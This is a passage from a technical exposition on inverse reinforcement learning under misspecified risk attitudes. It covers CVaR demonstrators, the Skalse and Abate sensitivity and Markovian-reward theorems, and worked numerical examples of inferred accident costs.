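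Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble with a mean cost of 2. A demonstrator who uses CVaR at level 0.6 scores the gamble at 3.33 and still usually takes it, so a Boltzmann learner identifies the better option correctly and only underestimates how much better it is. At level 0.4, the demonstrator usually chooses the sure cost, and the learner ranks the two options wrongly. The guarantee requires the learner's model to predict the demonstrator's most likely action correctly for every reward the demonstrator might have. No CVaR level below 1 satisfies this, because a sure cost can always lie between the gamble's mean and its CVaR.

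A yes-or-no standard treats a tiny error like a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. On this scale they prove some alarming results:

- If the demonstrator's policy differs from the learner's model by any amount, however small, the distance can come arbitrarily close to 1. This applies to every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.
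- If the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities slightly wrong, the distance can be 0.5 or more.

These statements describe the worst case. Suppose one demonstrator prefers the left of two options by 0.001 and another prefers the right by 0.001. With $\beta=1$, they go left 50.025 and 49.975 per cent of the time. Because they behave almost identically despite having opposite rewards, a tiny error can make the learner infer one demonstrator's reward from the other's behaviour. But a program that confused them would lose only 0.001 in reward by choosing the wrong option.

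The result about transition probabilities depends on rewards with large terms that cancel in expectation. If the learner believes an outcome has a probability of 0.2, adding 400 to its reward and subtracting 100 from the reward for the alternative leaves the expected reward unchanged, since $0.2\times400=0.8\times100$. If the true probability is 0.21, the same change raises the expected reward by 5. A learner that allows such rewards can therefore go badly wrong because of a small error in the probability. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward stays among them. The driving study sets such a limit by using a short list of features with weights that sum to 1.

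Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too show that small, carefully chosen biases can produce arbitrarily large errors in the reward. Under further assumptions, however, they prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, strong log-concavity, is hard to interpret and that nobody has established whether it usually holds. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical difference between rewards, because two rewards that differ only slightly can rank policies in opposite ways.

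In the accident example, mild caution causes a small error, and the error is serious only if the demonstrator is very cautious. When accidents are rare, a risk-neutral learner infers a cost of $10/\alpha$ for a demonstrator with CVaR level $\alpha$, while the true cost is 10. The estimate is 10.5 at level 0.95, an error of 5 per cent, and 25 at level 0.4. The worst-case theorems show that this pattern is not guaranteed to hold in every environment.

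Another way to limit the damage is to allow for suboptimal demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best expected return by no more than a stated amount. Their method is meant for unskilled demonstrators, but the same idea applies to cautious ones. If the true accident cost is 10, someone who pays 4 to avoid a gamble with a mean cost of 2 falls short by 2. A learner that allows for a shortfall of 2 keeps all accident costs of 10 or more, including the true one. A learner that allows for no shortfall keeps only costs of 20 or more. Allowing for a shortfall leaves a wider range of possible rewards, and someone has to specify the permitted amount in advance.

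### Preferences that no reward can express

In the cases so far, the risk-neutral learner has picked the wrong reward, but for some demonstrators no ordinary reward is correct. An ordinary reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether such a reward can reproduce a utility over the total return.

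Suppose someone can receive a payment of 1 or nothing at each of two steps and values the total by its square root. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 are then worth 0, 1 and 1.41, so a payment at the second step adds 1 if the first step brought nothing and 0.41 if it brought 1. If the state does not record the first payment, a Markovian reward must give the second payment the same value in both cases, so it cannot reproduce the square-root values.

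Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the return under one equals the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markovian reward can therefore turn the return into its logarithm, its exponential or a quadratic function of it, which are the usual utilities for expressing risk aversion. The theorem does not cover nested coherent risk measures, which do not apply a utility to the total return.

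Any policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal under some Markovian reward, so a risk-neutral learner that only needs to copy such a policy in the same environment can find a reward for it. The theorem is about ranking all policies correctly, which matters when a program cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

The proof also considers all sequences of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in a given environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, each state has only one possible history, so a Markovian reward can express any utility by assigning it at the end of each branch. Lazzati and Metelli's method of adding past rewards to the state works for a similar reason. But the reward for the tree depends on the tree's layout, and Skalse and Abate point out that it would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

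### Acting when the outcome is certain

A reward that fits a demonstrator's behaviour under risk can fail in a safer or more predictable task, because an inflated penalty affects choices everywhere, while a risk attitude affects them only where there is uncertainty.

Suppose a program has inferred an accident cost of 25 from the cautious demonstrator, whose true cost is 10. It must choose between a guaranteed scrape, which counts as an accident, and a detour that costs 24. CVaR leaves a guaranteed cost unchanged, so the demonstrator would accept the scrape and lose 10, while the program takes the detour and loses 24. The program makes this mistake for any detour that costs between 10 and 25.

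The size of the error depends on the choices the learner observes. Suppose the fine for returning the rental car late in Kwon and colleagues' scenario is $100. If a driver stops when the chance of a red light is 5 per cent, a risk-neutral learner will infer that the driver treats a $500 ticket as a loss of at least $2,000. It would then expect the same driver to pay, say, $1,500 to avoid a certain ticket. The error is much smaller for the cup towers, where a learner can explain the choice of the stable tower by valuing the 105 points at no more than 100, which is off by about 5 per cent. The errors differ because the two towers had almost the same expected value, while stopping at the light cost four times as much on average as driving on.

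A learner that wrongly assumes the demonstrator is risk-averse makes the opposite error and underestimates the cost of accidents. Suppose an accident costs a risk-neutral demonstrator 10, but the learner assumes the demonstrator uses CVaR at level 0.4. The learner attributes part of the demonstrator's care to risk aversion and infers an accident cost of only 4. A program that acts on this estimate will accept a certain accident to avoid a cost of 5. This may be the more dangerous mistake for a program that has to avoid harm, since the risk-neutral learner in the earlier example erred by avoiding accidents too eagerly.

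A model can fail on a new task for reasons other than misreading risk. Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models cannot guarantee the correct optimal policies under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor, even if they describe the demonstrator perfectly. A study of misread risk in people would therefore need to compare a risk-neutral and a risk-sensitive learner on a task that neither had seen. Singh and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both tested their models on the task that supplied the data, where an inflated cost does the least harm.
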